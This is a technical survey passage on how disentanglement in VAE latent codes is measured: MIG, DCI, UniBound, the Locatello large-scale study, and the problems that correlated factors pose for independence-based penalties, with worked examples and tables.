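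$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(f_k)}\Big(I(z_{j(k)};f_k)-\max_{j\neq j(k)}I(z_j;f_k)\Big)$$

Here j(k) is the dimension with the most information about factor k. Suppose that position, size and hue each take four equally common values, so each has an entropy of two bits. A model with four latent dimensions has these mutual informations, in bits:

| Factor | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ | Gap | Gap ÷ entropy |
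|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Size | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Hue | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The MIG is the average of the last column, 0.47. Position lowers it because z₂ is nearly a copy of z₁, and without z₂ the MIG would be 0.70. Averaging only the highest entry for each factor would give 0.80 with or without z₂. Chen and colleagues chose the gap because it is small both when one dimension copies another and when a model rotates the factors, so that several dimensions each hold some information about the same factor.

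The MIG does not fall when one dimension holds several factors. If the hue is fixed and one dimension records position and size exactly while the others stay unused, both gaps are two bits and the MIG is 1, even though moving the disc and resizing it change the same dimension. The MIG therefore measures compactness, the property that each factor occupies one dimension. Carbonneau and colleagues note that compactness is not always desirable. An angle stored as one number jumps at 360 degrees, whereas its sine and cosine change smoothly. By symmetry, the sine and cosine hold equal information about a uniformly distributed angle, so that factor's gap is zero.

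Two other scores are computed from the columns and measure modularity, the property that each dimension captures at most one factor. The modularity score, which Ridgeway and Mozer proposed in 2018, is 1 − S/(θ²(K − 1)) for each dimension, where θ is the largest entry in the dimension's column and S is the sum of the squares of the other entries. For z₃ this is 1 − 0.4²/(1.8² × 2), or 0.975. The average over the four dimensions is 0.99.

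DCI disentanglement, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in the same year, normally fills the table differently. A separate classifier, usually a set of decision trees, learns to predict each factor from all the latent dimensions, and the entries are the importance of each dimension to each prediction. Dividing a dimension's entries by their total gives its shares p_ik, and the score is

$$D=\sum_i \rho_i\Big(1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{ik}\log_K p_{ik}\Big)$$

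where ρ_i is dimension i's part of the table's total. A dimension that matters for only one factor contributes its full weight, and one that matters equally for all factors contributes nothing. If we apply the formula to the mutual informations above, z₁ and z₂ each score 1, z₃ scores 0.57 and z₄ scores 0.66, and the weighted average is 0.78.

| Code | MIG | Modularity | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
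| The four dimensions above | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| The same without z₂ | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Position and size in one dimension, hue fixed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the spare copy of position raises the MIG but lowers DCI disentanglement, because its average no longer includes a dimension with a perfect score. All three scores are still used, including beyond images. *GDLAM* (2026) applies them to learned codes for a robot's actions, with seven factors such as gripper motion.

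DCI disentanglement can also be a misleading measure of disentanglement. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) constructed a code with 11 factors and 11 dimensions in which each dimension has 80% of its importance on its own factor and 2% on each of the others. It scores only 0.6 because the many small shares add up to a large entropy. They also gave a two-factor example where the score is too high. One dimension captures the first factor cleanly, and the other holds very little information about either factor. The second dimension gets almost no weight, so the code scores 0.957.

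### Information spread over several dimensions

The MIG and modularity measure each dimension's information separately, so they miss the size in the mixed code from the first section, where z₁ records whether the disc is on the left and z₂ records whether it is either small and on the left or large and on the right. Neither dimension alone carries information about the size, so the size row contains only zeros and the MIG is 0.5. The two dimensions together determine the size exactly, but the values would be the same if the model had lost it altogether.

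Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, separate these cases. Take one factor y, one dimension z_ℓ, and the group of all the other dimensions, z with subscript \ℓ. Partial information decomposition divides the information that the whole code has about y into four non-negative parts:

$$I(y;z)=R+U_\ell+U_{\setminus\ell}+C$$

The redundant part R is available from dimension ℓ and also from the other dimensions. U_ℓ is available only from dimension ℓ, and U_∖ℓ only from the others. The complementary part C requires both. A second copy of position adds to R, and the information about size in the mixed code is one bit of C. In a disentangled code, nearly all the information about each factor should be unique to one dimension.

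The three mutual informations that researchers can compute are not enough to fix the four parts. They satisfy I(y; z_ℓ) = R + U_ℓ and I(y; z_∖ℓ) = R + U_∖ℓ, together with the equation above, which leaves one degree of freedom. Theorists have proposed several definitions to settle it. Tokui and Sato use bounds that hold for all of them. Subtracting the two equations shows that U_ℓ is at least I(y; z_ℓ) − I(y; z_∖ℓ), and their score, UniBound, is

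$$\mathrm{UniBound}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(f_k)}\max_\ell\big(I(f_k;z_\ell)-I(f_k;z_{\setminus\ell})\big)_+$$

where the plus sign replaces negative values by zero. The only change from the MIG is that each dimension competes with all the others together instead of with the best single one.

For example, let z₁ record which of four positions the disc occupies, let z₂ record whether it is in the left or right half, and let z₃ record which of the two places in that half it occupies. The dimensions hold 2, 1 and 1 bits about position, so the gap for position is 1 bit and its share of the MIG is 0.5. But z₂ and z₃ together also hold 2 bits, so UniBound is zero.

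Tokui and Sato tested the difference on a code that captures five Gaussian factors almost perfectly. They appended five more dimensions, each a mixture of all five factors plus noise, and made the mixtures stronger and stronger. The MIG fell only from 1.63 to 1.47, while UniBound fell from 1.63 to zero. (Both can exceed 1 here because the factors are continuous.)

Tokui and Sato then trained several kinds of VAE with six latent dimensions on dSprites and 3D Shapes, eight times each, and kept the better half of the runs for each score. On dSprites, FactorVAE had a higher MIG than β-VAE but a low UniBound, because it stored the same information in several dimensions. They suspect that its discriminator detected dependence between pairs of dimensions but missed dependence among larger groups. β-TCVAE separated position and scale, but it encoded orientation in complementary form, so no single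 dimension revealed it.

The decomposition also shows how far independence can help. The equations imply that

$$R-C=I(z_\ell;z_{\setminus\ell})-I(z_\ell;z_{\setminus\ell}\mid y)\le I(z_\ell;z_{\setminus\ell})$$

If a dimension is independent of all the others, the right-hand side is zero, and the redundant information about a factor cannot exceed the complementary information. Low total correlation therefore limits duplication but not complementary information. The mixed code has the maximum complementary information even though its total correlation is zero.

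### The 14,000-model study

Locatello and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2019 and extended it in 2020. They trained 14,400 models, covering six methods (β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II), six penalty strengths per method, and eight data sets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. They estimate that repeating the work would take nearly three years on one graphics processor.

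Five of the data sets already existed: dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D, SmallNORB (images of toys) and MPI3D (real images of a robotic arm). The other three were versions of dSprites with random colours, a noisy background, or random patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. Every method used the same convolutional networks, ten latent dimensions and batches of 64 images, and Locatello and colleagues fixed the six strengths for each method in advance. The factors vary independently in all the data sets, which is the assumption that makes independence a plausible stand-in for disentanglement.

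The penalties mostly lowered the measured total correlation, as intended. Locatello and colleagues sampled latent vectors for 10,000 images, fitted a Gaussian, and computed its total correlation. The plain VAE had the highest value on every data set except SmallNORB. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, total correlation fell on all eight data sets as the penalty grew. FactorVAE had low total correlation on every data set except SmallNORB, but the value did not keep falling as the penalty grew. The Gaussian fit detects only correlations, so these results do not rule out non-linear dependence.

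The disentanglement scores depended much less on the method. The six methods' score ranges, across strengths and seeds, overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. Locatello and colleagues then tried to predict each score from the training set-up. On average, the objective function explained 37% of the variance, and the objective and its strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. Two models that differ only in their seed therefore differ in score roughly 64% as much as two models picked at random, since √0.41 is 0.64.

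The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset. The objective explained 72% of the variance in MIG scores on SmallNORB but only 10% on the noisy version of dSprites, where the objective and regularization strength together explained 29%. Some methods might also have done better with strengths other than the six that Locatello and colleagues tried.

In a smaller experiment with a similar result, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of autoencoder on five data sets and found that none was best on all five (*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*). They used three seeds for each combination, so their ranking on any one data set is much less certain than one based on 50 seeds.

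### Choosing a model without labels

Someone with unlabelled data needs a way to tell good training runs from bad ones. Locatello and colleagues tested four quantities that can be computed without labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the VAE's lower bound and the total correlation of the sampled codes. They ranked the trained models by each quantity and compared these rankings with those from the seven disentanglement scores. Some rankings were correlated, but no pattern held across data sets and scores. In the same paper, they proved that independence alone cannot identify the true factors, which gives a reason to expect this result.

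They also asked whether a researcher could choose a method and strength on labelled data and reuse them elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they took the setting with the best score for one randomly chosen seed, data set and score, and compared it with a randomly selected model on a new seed. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well:

| | Same data set | Different data set |
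|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Ties count as successes, so a random choice would succeed slightly more than half the time, and 52.7% is therefore close to chance. Reaching 81.9% requires labels for the same data set, and someone with those labels could train with them directly. Good settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and its coloured version.

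Chen and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2018, writing that they were the first to show a "strong quantifiable relation between factorial representations and disentanglement". Their evidence was that lower total correlation went with a higher MIG, but this was in averages over 40 seeds, which remove most of the effect of the seed.

The variance shares above show how much this can matter. Adding the strength to the objective raised the explained share by 22 percentage points, and the seed accounted for 41. Suppose that a single method has variance in these proportions. Suppose also that β fully determines both the total correlation and the average score, and that the two are linearly related. Averaging over 40 seeds at each β reduces the seed's share from 41 to about 1, so the correlation between total correlation and average score would be −√(22/23), or −0.98. Across individual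 models it would be −√(22/63), or −0.59, and among models with the same β it would be zero. Total correlation could then help to choose β but not to choose between runs with the same β, and Locatello and colleagues found that even the best strength varied between data sets and scores.

The two teams also used different methods. Chen and colleagues used fully connected networks on dSprites and computed the MIG from sampled latent vectors, treating the shape as noise. Locatello and colleagues used convolutional networks and much smaller batches for β-TCVAE, and computed the MIG from the encoder's means. Chen and colleagues claimed a strong relation in their 2018 paper, but in its conclusion they mentioned only "some evidence in simple datasets with uniform factors".

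In *Disentanglement in Difference*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE on dSprites and tracked total correlation and the MIG during training. Total correlation fell in all three models, while the MIG fluctuated and sometimes declined. This is weak evidence on its own, because they used one setting per model and were proposing a rival method.

Their rival method, a generative adversarial network, allows a more direct comparison. Its latent vector has independent coordinates by design, because each image starts from numbers drawn independently between −1 and 1. An additional network compares how the image changes along different coordinates, and training makes those changes as different as possible. With this network, the MIG on dSprites was 0.66, against 0.38 for FactorVAE. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the scores were much lower, and differences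 in independence cannot explain the drop because the latent vector was still independent by design.

### Sampled codes and their means

The training penalties of β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE apply to vectors sampled from the encoder's distributions, but users of the trained models normally take the means of those distributions as the representation. Locatello and colleagues found that as they strengthened the penalties in β-VAE and β-TCVAE, the total correlation of the sampled vectors fell while that of the means rose substantially. FactorVAE showed the same effect to a lesser extent. In many models, the means had a much higher total correlation than the samples.

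They report this gap without explaining it, but a simple example shows how it can arise. Let two latent dimensions have the same mean, a weak signal s with variance 0.01 across the data set, and let the encoder add independent noise with variance 0.99 to each. Both sampled dimensions then have variance one, as the prior requires, and their covariance is 0.01. The results depend on whether we include the noise:

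| | Correlation | Total correlation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled dimensions | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Means | 1 | infinite |

With 10,000 images, random error alone produces correlations of about 0.01 between independent dimensions, so no test could reliably detect the dependence in the samples. A penalty on total correlation would also have almost no effect, since even with a weight of 100 it would be only 0.005 nats. Yet the means are exact copies of each other. If the copies are imperfect and share nine-tenths of their variance, the means have a correlation of 0.9 and a total correlation of 0.83 nats, and the samples still look independent.

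A stronger KL penalty pushes more dimensions into this state, where their means are tiny and their noise is close to the prior's. This would explain why dependence among the means grew as dependence among the samples shrank. It also fits Do and Tran's finding that correlation matrices computed from means misrepresent how independent a VAE's dimensions are.

Shrinking a signal does not remove it from the means, because a classifier can rescale it when there is no noise. A shrunken signal can also change scores computed from the means. Suppose z₁ encodes the disc's position precisely, and the mean of z₂ is a copy of the position at a tenth of the size. In the sampled codes, z₂ carries only about 0.005 nats of information about the position, so the MIG's gap for that factor is almost as large as it would be without z₂. In the means, both dimensions determine the position exactly, so the gap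 is zero. Locatello and colleagues' version of Kim and Mnih's score would be unaffected, because it drops every dimension whose variance is below 0.05.

DIP-VAE-I applies its penalty to the means, which had consistently low total correlation. DIP-VAE-II applies its penalty to the samples, and its means were close to uncorrelated on some data sets, such as 3D Shapes, but not on dSprites or MPI3D. Despite the low total correlation of its means, DIP-VAE-I had disentanglement scores comparable to those of the other methods, except on one measure, where its scores were lower.

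### When scores disagree

How closely low dependence goes with disentanglement also depends on the score used to measure disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on 3D Shapes, a FactorVAE with a MIG of 0.66 and a DIP-VAE-I with a MIG of 0.33. When they varied one latent dimension at a time and looked at the resulting images, the two models seemed about equally disentangled, and the DIP-VAE-I was arguably better. The DIP-VAE-I also scores higher on DCI disentanglement, with 0.94 against 0.77 for the FactorVAE.

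Across all the models, most of the scores were strongly correlated on dSprites and two of its variants but only mildly on the other data sets. Modularity was the clearest exception. To find out why, Locatello and colleagues separated the table of factors and dimensions from the formula that summarises it, and computed every combination of the two. The MIG and SAP formulas agreed closely when applied to the same table, since both compare the best two dimensions for each factor. DCI disentanglement agreed less with either. Changing the table while keeping the formula also reordered the models, because different estimates gave different results for which factors a model had mixed. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula, ideally with both tree importances and mutual information.

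In recent results, the ranking of models still depends on the metric. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on 3D Shapes, β-VAE had a higher MIG than FactorVAE (0.47 against 0.39) but a lower DCI disentanglement (0.32 against 0.38). On the same data set, Roy and colleagues found that DIP-VAE-II ranked first on DCI and Kim and Mnih's metric, while β-VAE ranked first on MIG and SAP. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that even two correlated metrics can select different models.

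Part of the problem is that these scores assume the factors line up with the latent axes. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) instead estimates a direction in latent space for each factor and computes versions of the MIG and Kim and Mnih's score along those directions. With ten seeds per model, the change raised some models' scores and lowered others', and the paper's own model gained most. A low MIG can therefore mean a model has separated the factors along tilted directions. Whether that counts as disentangled depends on the definition. Higgins, Amos and colleagues allow any choice of axes within a subspace but still require separate subspaces for separate factors.

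Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores on codes they built from known factors, so poor training could not cause a wrong result. No score was reliable in every setting, and some failures appeared only when the factors were correlated. Even with independent factors, the number of latent dimensions affected the results. For codes that mixed the factors linearly, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the codes still mixed the factors.

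Small samples cause a different error. One common score, the mean correlation coefficient, matches each factor with a different latent dimension and averages the correlations of the pairs. Joshi and colleagues found that random numbers unrelated to the factors scored 0.83 when there were half as many dimensions as samples. They advise using many more samples than dimensions and reporting the score of a random code for comparison. The 14,000-model study used ten dimensions and 10,000 images, so it was far from this problem. Its scores were fairly stable when Locatello and colleagues computed them twice from samples of that size, but much less stable with 100 images.

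### Usefulness for later tasks

Disentanglement might still be worth pursuing if it made later learning easier. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each true factor from the encoder's means, using 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled images. On the variants of dSprites, and to some degree on 3D Shapes, models with higher disentanglement scores gave more accurate classifiers, for every score except modularity. The link was weaker or absent on the other data sets. Some scores may also partly reflect how much information a model has kept, and more information would help a classifier however the model arranged it.

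To test whether disentanglement reduces the number of labels needed, they divided each classifier's accuracy with 100 labelled images by its accuracy with 10,000. A ratio near one means that the extra 9,900 images added little. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher ratios. The main exception was 3D Shapes, where models with a high MIG or DCI disentanglement score had higher ratios when the classifier used decision trees. A ratio can also be high because the classifier is poor even with 10,000 images, as with some AnnealedVAE models on the version of dSprites with *The Scream*.

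Total correlation did no better as a guide. Its rank correlation with classification accuracy ranged from mildly negative to mildly positive, depending on the data set.

These negative results apply to one kind of task, recovering the factors themselves, and to models that rarely separated the factors well. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with some labels might give different results. They also cite two studies with more positive findings. In one, disentangled representations reduced the number of examples needed to solve visual puzzles that require reasoning about how the factors change across a sequence of images. In the other, disentangled representations limited the influence of an unobserved sensitive attribute on predictions. The benefits in both studies were associated with particular scores, including DCI disentanglement and Kim and Mnih's score.

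## When the true factors are themselves correlated

In most of the experiments so far, the factors varied independently by design, but real factors are often correlated. Landscape photographs, for example, differ in altitude and temperature, and temperature tends to fall as altitude rises. Suppose these two factors are jointly Gaussian, each with mean zero and variance one, and have a correlation of −0.8. A perfect encoder records altitude in z₁ and temperature in z₂, so its latent dimensions have the same correlation as the factors. Without the encoder's noise, their total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or 0.51 nats. With FactorVAE's best dSprites setting, which weights the total correlation by 41, the penalty on the perfect code would be about 21 nats per image.

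A model can avoid this penalty by encoding the sum and the difference of altitude and temperature. These are uncorrelated, and for Gaussian factors they are also independent. A decoder can recover both factors from them, but changing the altitude alone changes both the sum and the difference, so the code is entangled.

The same happens with the eight discs from the first section, where three of the four discs on the left are small and three of the four on the right are large. A code that records position and size has a total correlation of 0.19 bits. Suppose z₂ records whether the disc follows the majority pattern (small on the left or large on the right) instead of its size. Three quarters of the discs on each side follow the pattern, so z₂ is independent of position and the total correlation is zero. This mixed code still determines position and size exactly, and it scores better than the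 correct code on every test of independence.

Even a plain VAE has this bias, because its prior has independent dimensions. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved that a model with such a prior can match the data distribution exactly only if its latent dimensions mix the correlated factors. A disentangled model would generate hot mountain tops far more often than they occur in the photographs. Its average log-likelihood is below the best possible value by at least the total correlation of the factors, which is 0.51 nats per image in the example.

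### How close an independent code can get

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, worked out how well latent dimensions can match known, correlated factors under different constraints. They allow any invertible linear transformation of the latent vector and maximise the total correlation coefficient between each dimension and its own factor. For altitude and temperature, their formulas give these correlations, ignoring signs:

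| Constraint on the code | With its own factor | With the other factor | Between the dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dimensions uncorrelated with each other | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Each dimension uncorrelated with the other factor | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |

Łazęcka and Szczurek prove that the ordering in the first column holds in general. The code in the middle row is the best independent one, but it is entangled, because raising the altitude by one standard deviation at a fixed temperature changes z₁ by 1.49 and z₂ by 0.75.

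Some scores would not reveal this. The mean correlation coefficient of that code is 0.89, which looks like a success. Joshi and colleagues found that this score can reach 0.97 for mixed codes when the factors are strongly correlated, while DCI disentanglement is too low for codes that separate the factors correctly.

### What models learn from correlated data

Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 models without labels, using the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues. They sampled the training images so that two factors followed a noisy straight line and the others were independent. The correlated pairs were object size and viewing angle in 3D Shapes, orientation and horizontal position in dSprites, and two joints of the robotic arm in MPI3D. Two other versions of 3D Shapes linked object colour to size or to viewing angle. A parameter σ sets the spread around the line as a fraction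 of each factor's range, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

The entanglement score for two factors uses decision trees trained to predict each factor from the latent dimensions. Each factor is linked to the dimensions that mattered for predicting it, and the weaker links are gradually removed by raising an importance threshold. The score is the highest threshold at which shared dimensions still connect the two factors. The table shows average scores for size and viewing angle over 180 models per setting, along with the approximate correlation between the two factors and the total correlation of a Gaussian pair with the same correlation.

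| σ | Correlation | Total correlation (nats) | Score of the correlated pair | Median score of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No correlation | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was much smaller on the other two data sets. As the correlation increased from none to its strongest level, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 on dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 on MPI3D. Uncorrelated pairs already scored 0.13 on dSprites and about 0.15 on MPI3D.

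On 3D Shapes, correlation most harmed the performance of FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, the two methods that penalise total correlation directly. They had the lowest scores without correlation (0.03 and 0.05) and the highest at σ = 0.2 (0.48 and 0.41).

The entangled dimensions resembled the sum and difference of altitude and temperature. In the model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2, one dimension followed the line along which the two factors were correlated, and another ran across it. That model could reconstruct combinations that had almost no chance of appearing in training, such as large objects at small viewing angles. The latent vectors for these combinations regularly extended the pattern of the training data, so the model had mixed the two factors without losing either.

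The usual disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger, because they average over all the factors. When Träuble and colleagues computed the scores for the two correlated factors alone, only DCI tracked the entanglement.

### Repairing the code with labels

Since the entangled dimensions still contain both factors, a few labels can separate the two. Träuble and colleagues found the two dimensions using labelled images, fitted a linear regression from those dimensions to the two factors, and replaced the dimensions with the predictions. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the score for uncorrelated pairs. At σ = 0.2, 100 labels lowered it from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15.

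Linear regression fails for factors without a natural order, such as colour. For these factors, a small neural network trained on 1,000 labels lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and viewing angle. The labelled images came from data with independent factors, so anyone using this method must be able to find or produce images in which the factors are not correlated.

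Another fix is applied during training and needs no factor labels. The model sees pairs of images that differ in one factor, without being told which, and training forces the dimensions that seem unchanged to have the same distribution for both images. Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models this way on 3D Shapes, and many had a perfect DCI score regardless of how strongly the factors were correlated.

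### Minimal and sufficient dimensions

The repaired codes have dependent dimensions, so an independence test would reject them. Almudévar and Ortega therefore define disentanglement without requiring independence. A dimension z_j is minimal for a factor f_i if it carries no information about the image beyond what f_i provides. It is sufficient if it carries all the information that the image has about f_i. Their scores for a pair are

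$$m_{ij}=\frac{I(z_j;f_i)}{I(z_j;x)},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{I(f_i;z_j)}{I(f_i;x)}$$

The minimality of the whole code is an average over dimensions, using the best factor for each dimension. Its sufficiency is an average over factors, using the best dimension for each factor.

The altitude code passes both tests. It carries information about temperature only because altitude does, so once we know the altitude, z₁ adds nothing about temperature. Almudévar and Ortega prove that once its factor is known, a minimal dimension does not depend on the other factors or on nuisances (irrelevant variations such as shadows). They also prove that a dimension is sufficient exactly when the whole code has all the information about the factor and the other dimensions add nothing to what this one provides.

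To compute the scores, they divide each latent dimension into bins and treat the latent vector as a deterministic function of the image, so I(z_j; x) becomes the entropy of the bin labels.

The first toy experiment used codes built by hand from four factors with five values each, with 5,000 samples and 20 cells. One setting controlled how dependent the factors were, and another controlled how much the code mixed them. Minimality and sufficiency were the only scores that equalled one for a perfect code at every level of dependence. MIG, SAP and DCI disentanglement scored below one even when the factors were independent. In a second experiment, adding irrelevant variation to a perfect code lowered only minimality.

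For a code that mixes the factors by a fixed amount, minimality and sufficiency scores rise as the factors become more dependent. This is intended, because at the extreme all the factors are identical and mixing them changes nothing. But a high score on strongly correlated data is therefore weaker evidence of separation than the same score on independent data.

The scores also depend on the number of cells. Suppose a dimension records a factor with four equally common values, and irrelevant variation spreads the dimension's values evenly over its range. With 20 cells its minimality is at most ln 4/ln 20, or 0.46, and with 100 cells at most 0.30. Almudévar and Ortega found that more cells made minimality more sensitive to nuisances and made both scores less sensitive to correlations between factors. They also found that the scores ranked trained models almost identically for every number of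 cells tested.

For those models, they trained 36 encoders on each of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D. Sufficiency had the most stable rank correlation with the accuracy of classifiers given one latent dimension and 1,000 samples. This is not surprising, since both measure how well the best single dimension predicts a factor. The result for minimality is more impressive, because it correlated strongly and consistently with a separate score for how little a dimension changes when someone alters the other factors. Most other scores correlated with it weakly or negatively.

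The idea behind minimality can also be used as a training penalty. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) trains a block of dimensions for each labelled attribute and penalizes dependence between that block and the others given the attribute. It uses a discriminator as FactorVAE does, but shuffles latent vectors only among images with the same attribute value. If z₁ records position exactly, it is constant among the discs on the left, so shuffling it there changes nothing and the perfect code is not penalized. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) points out that when one label covers several unlabelled subtypes that correlate with other attributes, the penalty can remove information about the subtypes.

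### The dependency-aware gap

Watcharasupat and Lerch (2021), in *Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes*, corrected the MIG instead of replacing it. In a perfect code for correlated factors, the runner-up dimension for factor k is the one that records a related factor j, and it shares I(f_k; f_j) with factor k. The largest possible gap is then H(f_k) − I(f_k; f_j), which is the conditional entropy H(f_k | f_j). They divide by this in place of H(f_k):

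$$\mathrm{DMIG}(f_k)=\frac{I(f_k;z_k)-I(f_k;z_j)}{H(f_k\mid f_j)}$$

If no factor belongs to the runner-up dimension, the formula goes back to H(f_k). For the two codes of the eight discs, the measures are:

| Code | Total correlation (bits) | MIG | Dependency-aware gap | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and size | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position and majority pattern | 0 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

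The mixed code ranks first on total correlation and second on the other four measures. But its 0.50 on the dependency-aware gap is the average of 1.23 for position and −0.23 for size. The value for position exceeds one because the correction allows for a second dimension that records size, and the mixed code has none.

Watcharasupat and Lerch tested the dependency-aware gap on a VAE trained on musical notes, using two strongly correlated sound properties, brightness and depth. The MIG stayed around 0.01, although rank correlations showed that the model had encoded both properties. The dependency-aware gap reflected this better, but it rose well above one, partly because the conditional entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. It also breaks down when one factor determines another, because for discrete factors the denominator is then zero.

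### Penalising the shape of the support

All the measures above need the true factor values. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) replaced independence with a weaker condition that needs no labels. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur. It factorises if every combination of values across its dimensions can occur, however rarely. A cow on sand is unusual but possible, so animal and background can be strongly correlated and still have a factorised support.

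*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) derived the same condition earlier from causal reasoning. It proves that the dimensions of a disentangled representation have factorised support even when an unobserved common cause correlates them, provided that this cause does not rule out any combination of their values.

Roth and colleagues penalise departures from this condition. For each pair of latent dimensions, they combine every value of one dimension in the batch with every value of the other. They then find the combination that lies farthest from any real latent vector and add up these distances over the pairs:

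$$\sum_{i<j}\;\max_{a\in Z_i,\;b\in Z_j}\;\min_{n}\;\big\|(a,b)-(z_i^{(n)},z_j^{(n)})\big\|$$

Here Z_i is the set of values of dimension i in the batch, and n runs over the images in the batch. The reconstruction term stops the model from reducing the penalty to zero by giving every image the same vector.

If two factors each range from 0 to 1 and every combination is possible, their support is a square. A code that records them exactly has no penalty in a large enough batch, whatever their correlation. If the code rotates the square by 45 degrees, the support becomes a diamond. The corners of the surrounding square are empty, and each lies 0.5 from the nearest point of the diamond. The penalty therefore detects a rotation that total correlation may favour. It cannot detect rotations of the Gaussian altitude and temperature, because their support is the whole plane before and after any rotation.

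Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models and measured their DCI disentanglement on data with independent factors. The table gives median scores for 3D Shapes, multiplied by 100. The correlated pairs had σ = 0.1. In the last column, one factor was correlated with all the others at σ = 0.2.

| Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
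| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Support penalty alone | 78.3 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with support penalty | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| β-TCVAE | 77.1 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| FactorVAE | 66.1 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 46.8 | 31.6 |

The support penalty helps but does not solve the problem. With three correlated pairs, the combined method lost almost half of its score. On dSprites, one correlated pair lowered β-VAE's score from 32.2 to 9.5 and the combined method's from 49.9 to 19.7.

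The penalty is sensitive to outliers because it depends on the single farthest combination, but averaging the distances instead made the results worse, lowering them from 76.9 to 61.1 on uncorrelated data. Each pass through the data takes 60 seconds, compared with 52 for β-VAE and 96 for FactorVAE. The distance is also useful for comparing trained models without labels, since lower values went with higher disentanglement scores, though less closely when the training data were strongly correlated.

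Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, note that there is no proof that this penalty recovers the factors. Their method finds sharp jumps in the density of the latent vectors and aligns the jumps with the axes. It allows correlated factors, but it guarantees recovery only of the interval between jumps that each factor lies in.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains the model so that recombined latent vectors still produce valid images, with no penalty on dependence or support. On 3D Shapes with one, two or three pairs of factors correlated at σ = 0.1, the model's DCI score was about 0.80, compared with 0.84 without correlation. The drop could be chance, since each setting had three seeds and scores varied by up to 0.1 between them.

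### Independence as a default

Each replacement needs something that an independence test does not:

| Replacement | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Minimality and sufficiency | Labels for every factor, and cells for every continuous dimension |
| Dependency-aware gap | Labels, a dimension assigned to each factor, and an estimate of conditional entropy |
| Independence given the attribute | Attribute labels during training |
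| Training on image pairs | Pairs that differ in only a few factors |
| Support penalty | Bounded factors, and batches that contain nearly every pairwise combination |

The last requirement fails when one factor determines another. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a resistor in a circuit. A thermostat can correlate the surrounding temperature with the current, yet both remain free to vary. But the resistance is a function of the temperature, so most combinations of the two never occur, and we cannot tell from such data that they are separate factors.

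Without labels or pairs, independence is still a reasonable first assumption if the correlations are weak. The total correlation of a Gaussian pair grows roughly with the square of the correlation, so the penalty on a perfect code is only 0.02 nats when the correlation is 0.2. In experiments by Träuble and colleagues, models could still largely separate factors this weakly correlated.

Träuble and colleagues also explain why a model should not just reproduce the correlations in its training data. Foot length and body height go together in most samples of people, partly because both depend on age and sex. A model that stores them as one "size" factor will do badly on a population where the relationship differs, and it cannot change one without the other. If one of the correlated factors is a protected attribute, decisions based on the other will also depend on it. These are good reasons to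 want separate dimensions, but they don't justify penalizing dependence in the training sample, because that rewards codes that mix the factors.

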